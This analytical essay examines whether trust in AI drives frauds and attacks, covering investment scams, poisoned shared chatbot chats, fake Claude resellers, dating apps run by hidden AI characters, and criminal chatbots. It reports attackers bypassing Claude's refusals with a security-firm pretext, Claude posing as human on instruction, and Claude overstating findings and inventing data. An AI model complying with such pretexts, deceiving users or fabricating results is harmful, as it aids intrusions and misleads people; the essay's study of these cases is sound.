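Fraudsters don't need AI to persuade people to hand over large sums for implausible returns. The table can't show whether mentioning AI helps, because it leaves out the people who turned each offer down. Regulators also tend to pursue schemes that have already taken a lot of money, so the table is missing offers that failed, whether or not they mentioned AI.

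A rise in the number of AI investment frauds would not show that mentioning AI makes an offer more likely to succeed, either. Suppose that fraudsters make the same number of offers every year, and the share that mention AI grows from 10% to 50%. The number of successful AI frauds would grow fivefold even if those offers succeeded no more often than others.

### AI tips alongside fake experts

Other schemes combined claims about AI with fake experts and fake investors. In December 2025 the SEC sued three supposed cryptocurrency platforms and four "investment clubs" over an alleged $14 million fraud. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, many of the clubs' advertisements used deepfake videos of well-known financial professionals. People who responded joined WhatsApp groups, where fake professors discussed the markets and fictitious members posted screenshots of successful trades.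 The clubs also gave tips supposedly generated by AI, then asked members to open accounts on the platforms.

An SEC official quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Charges Crypto Trading Platforms and Investment Clubs* said that the fraudsters had built trust by posing as financial professionals and promising profits from AI tips. A victim might therefore have trusted the professor, the other members or the AI.

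In *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, Romero (2026) reports a similar case in which more than 300 investors lost $12.5 million to a fake AI trading platform. The SEC says the people behind it impersonated advisers at two real financial firms, Raymond James and Citadel Securities. They may have doubted that AI alone would be persuasive enough. In the German experiment on sunscreen, people did trust information more when it seemed to come from a professor than from a chatbot. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) puts losses from fake AI stock-trading schemes at more than $15 million, but that figure may include losses by some of the same victims.

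The investment clubs used AI as both a lure and a tool, so the same victim could have overestimated how well it could predict prices and underestimated how well it could fake a video. A second CFTC advisory, from March 2025, warns that fraudsters use AI to create fakes, including voices, live video chats and trading websites.

### Malware in shared chatbot conversations

In December 2025 the security company Huntress investigated an infected Mac whose owner had searched Google for ways to free up disk space. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reports that two prominent results led to conversations on the real ChatGPT and Grok websites. An attacker had created and publicly shared these conversations. They looked like ordinary troubleshooting advice, but following their instructions installed a program that steals passwords and other data. The owner followed the instructions on ChatGPT's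 site.

The trick works because anyone can steer a chatbot into writing something and then share the conversation. A reader who sees the chatbot's real web address may not realize that an attacker arranged the advice. Thinking the chatbot less intelligent might not protect the reader, because the advice looked simple enough for any chatbot to get right.

Huntress writes that the victim believed the advice came from a trusted AI assistant. Its analysts inferred this from the search and what followed, and they give no statement from the victim. They also note that the victim may have trusted other things, including Google's ranking, the web address and the familiar format. People often copy instructions from forums too, so the victim may have had no particular opinion of AI.

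Other companies found similar lures. Tech Edition's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025) describes one aimed at people looking for ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. A search advertisement led to a shared ChatGPT conversation that looked like an installation guide. These victims wanted a popular product, and criminals also hide malware in fake copies of software unrelated to AI. Kroll, another security company, attributes a similar infection partly to trust in the ChatGPT brand and partly to the user's belief that an ordinary technical fault needed fixing.

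A later case suggests that the web address can matter more than the chatbot's reputation. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes malicious instructions presented as an Apple Support guide on a genuine AI platform. The victim saw no misspelled address or security warning, and the guide relied on Apple's authority rather than a chatbot's.

Reports of the same trick from several companies are good evidence that it exists, but not that it is common or that belief in AI makes it work. These companies sell protection against such attacks. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, warn that security firms have an incentive to present small-scale experiments by criminals as a major trend.

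### Fake access to real models

Some fraudsters exploit demand for a particular model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic login details, which it then sold.

These customers chose Claude by name, so they probably valued its abilities, although the discount would have attracted them too. Hughes and colleagues also found more scams involving fake Claude access on criminal forums in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source to report this kind of fraud.

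Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI company Moonshot of the opposite substitution. It says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If so, people's beliefs about which model they are using may depend on little more than its name. However, Anthropic competes with Moonshot and made the claim while accusing it of copying Claude's abilities without permission.

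### When victims think AI is human

Fraudsters can also benefit when people don't suspect AI. Anthropic reports that a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters using Claude chatted with at least 25,000 people. They produced about 2.4 million messages, or up to 94 per person. Users had to pay when they ran out of free messages and matches.

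The studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI characters, to make video calls and follow users on social media. A user who had a video call with one of them might reasonably conclude that the other profiles were real too. The romance-scam experiment did not test whether such calls have this effect.

The users' belief that they were talking to a person is better documented here than in most cases, because the service was designed to maintain it. Claude was instructed never to reveal that it was automated. But the studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot, so some people probably had doubts and may have kept using the apps anyway.

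On the forums studied by Hughes and colleagues, some people who made money from fake romantic or sexual relationships complained that exposure to AI content had made potential victims warier. One user advised another, who worked with a real woman, to advertise that she was real and charge more. Another said that replying in a cloned voice made people trust him, and that he occasionally used a deepfake for a live video call. These claims are unverified and come from people who practice deception. They suggest that knowing about chatbots may make people ask for more proof, which helps only if the proof is hard to fake.

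### Criminals disappointed by AI

After ChatGPT's release, sellers on criminal forums began advertising "Dark AI" chatbots such as WormGPT. They claimed that these chatbots would answer any request, and often that the chatbots had been trained specially for crime. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 forum threads related to AI from November 2022 to December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

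Forum users were excited about these chatbots, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully to learn hacking or build working tools. Many users found them of little use, and some reported that the chatbots could not produce usable code without expert guidance. Enthusiastic posts often showed a chatbot discussing illegal subjects in very general terms. Some users may have assumed that a chatbot that answered questions about a task could also do it.

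In 2024, people who said they had developed one of these products admitted that it was little more than an unrestricted chatbot. They said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small, openly available model, and that anyone could get equal or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

This case has some of the best evidence that people overestimate AI's intelligence, because the evidence comes from users' own posts and a seller's apparent confession. The losses are unclear. Many people asked for free access, so interest does not show how many paid, and buyers of criminal tools are unlikely to complain to a regulator.

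Successful users might also have kept quiet. Hughes and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that real successes would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides, as earlier criminal innovations did. Their data come from forums anyone can join, and so provide less evidence about organised groups that communicate privately.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of the dark-web forum Dread, found 109 mentions of WormGPT, FraudGPT and similar products. The study interprets this as a sign that such tools have a measurable presence in online crime, but a mention could be an advertisement, a question or a complaint. Discussion of AI was also concentrated in the forum's hacking section, not in its sections on fraud and stolen payment cards.

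### Attackers who relied on Claude

More skilled attackers can also get false results from AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, and Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the detailed work.

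Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, but gives no example of an attacker acting on a false one, so the case shows only that attackers could overrely on AI.

In one example in the report, Claude works for one to four hours, and a human operator then spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The operator is relying heavily on Claude, since nobody could repeat hours of work in ten minutes. That may still have been sensible, because a false password does the attacker little harm if it fails when someone tries it.

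Some outsiders were less impressed by the campaign. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said in a news article reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the attackers were not inventing anything new. Anthropic also has mixed incentives in reporting misuse, because such reports are embarrassing but advertise how capable Claude is. Its report on this campaign recommends that defenders use AI too.

### Expectations that became more accurate

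High expectations of AI that would have been badly wrong in 2023 had become more realistic for some attackers by 2026. Anthropic reports that one French-speaking activist used Claude to gain internal access to at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. Members of another group often left the details of an intrusion to AI and may not have understood the systems they were attacking.

One attacker's high opinion of AI seems to have affected their choice of targets. Anthropic says that this person attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of accessing an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed. The stated goal is direct evidence of what the attacker wanted, although they may have valued the model for resale as well as for its abilities.

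Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that how well attackers organise AI systems to work together matters more.

Hughes and colleagues extended their forum data to July 2026 and found that many criminals had adopted Claude for ordinary programming. But beginners still complained about the results, and getting anything useful still took considerable expertise. Others finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it.

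Both accounts may be right about the people they cover. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse", while open forums attract many beginners. The 14 successes out of 42, compared with the handful out of about 30 in 2025, therefore don't show that attackers' success rate rose. The same expectation of AI can be accurate for someone who can direct several AI systems but too high for someone who expects one prompt to do everything.

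### Which schemes depend on belief in AI

Most of these schemes have close equivalents that don't involve AI.

| Scheme | Evidence of what victims believed | Could a similar scheme work without that belief? |
|---|---|---|
| AI investments | Promises to investors, but little about why they joined | Yes, with another supposed source of profit |
| Malicious shared conversations | Analysts' inferences from what victims did | Yes, on another website people trust |
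| Cheap Claude access | Customers tried to buy Claude by name | Yes, with another product in demand |
| Dating apps | The studio hid its use of AI and tracked suspicion | Yes, with paid human writers, but at higher cost |
| Criminal chatbots | Users' own posts and a seller's apparent admission | Only by selling something else, such as ready-made hacking tools |

However, if a fraudster had used another story, the same people might not have believed it. Suppose an AI investment offer and an otherwise identical currency offer would each attract 100 people out of 10,000, including 60 who would accept either one. Mentioning AI would not change the total number of victims, but 40 people would lose money only because the offer mentioned AI, and 40 who would have accepted only the currency offer would avoid the loss.

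Fraudsters' advertising records could provide the missing comparison if a group had shown similar offers with and without AI to similar people. Investigators could compare how many people responded to each, then ask victims what had persuaded them, though victims who have since learned about the fraud may misremember what they believed at the time.
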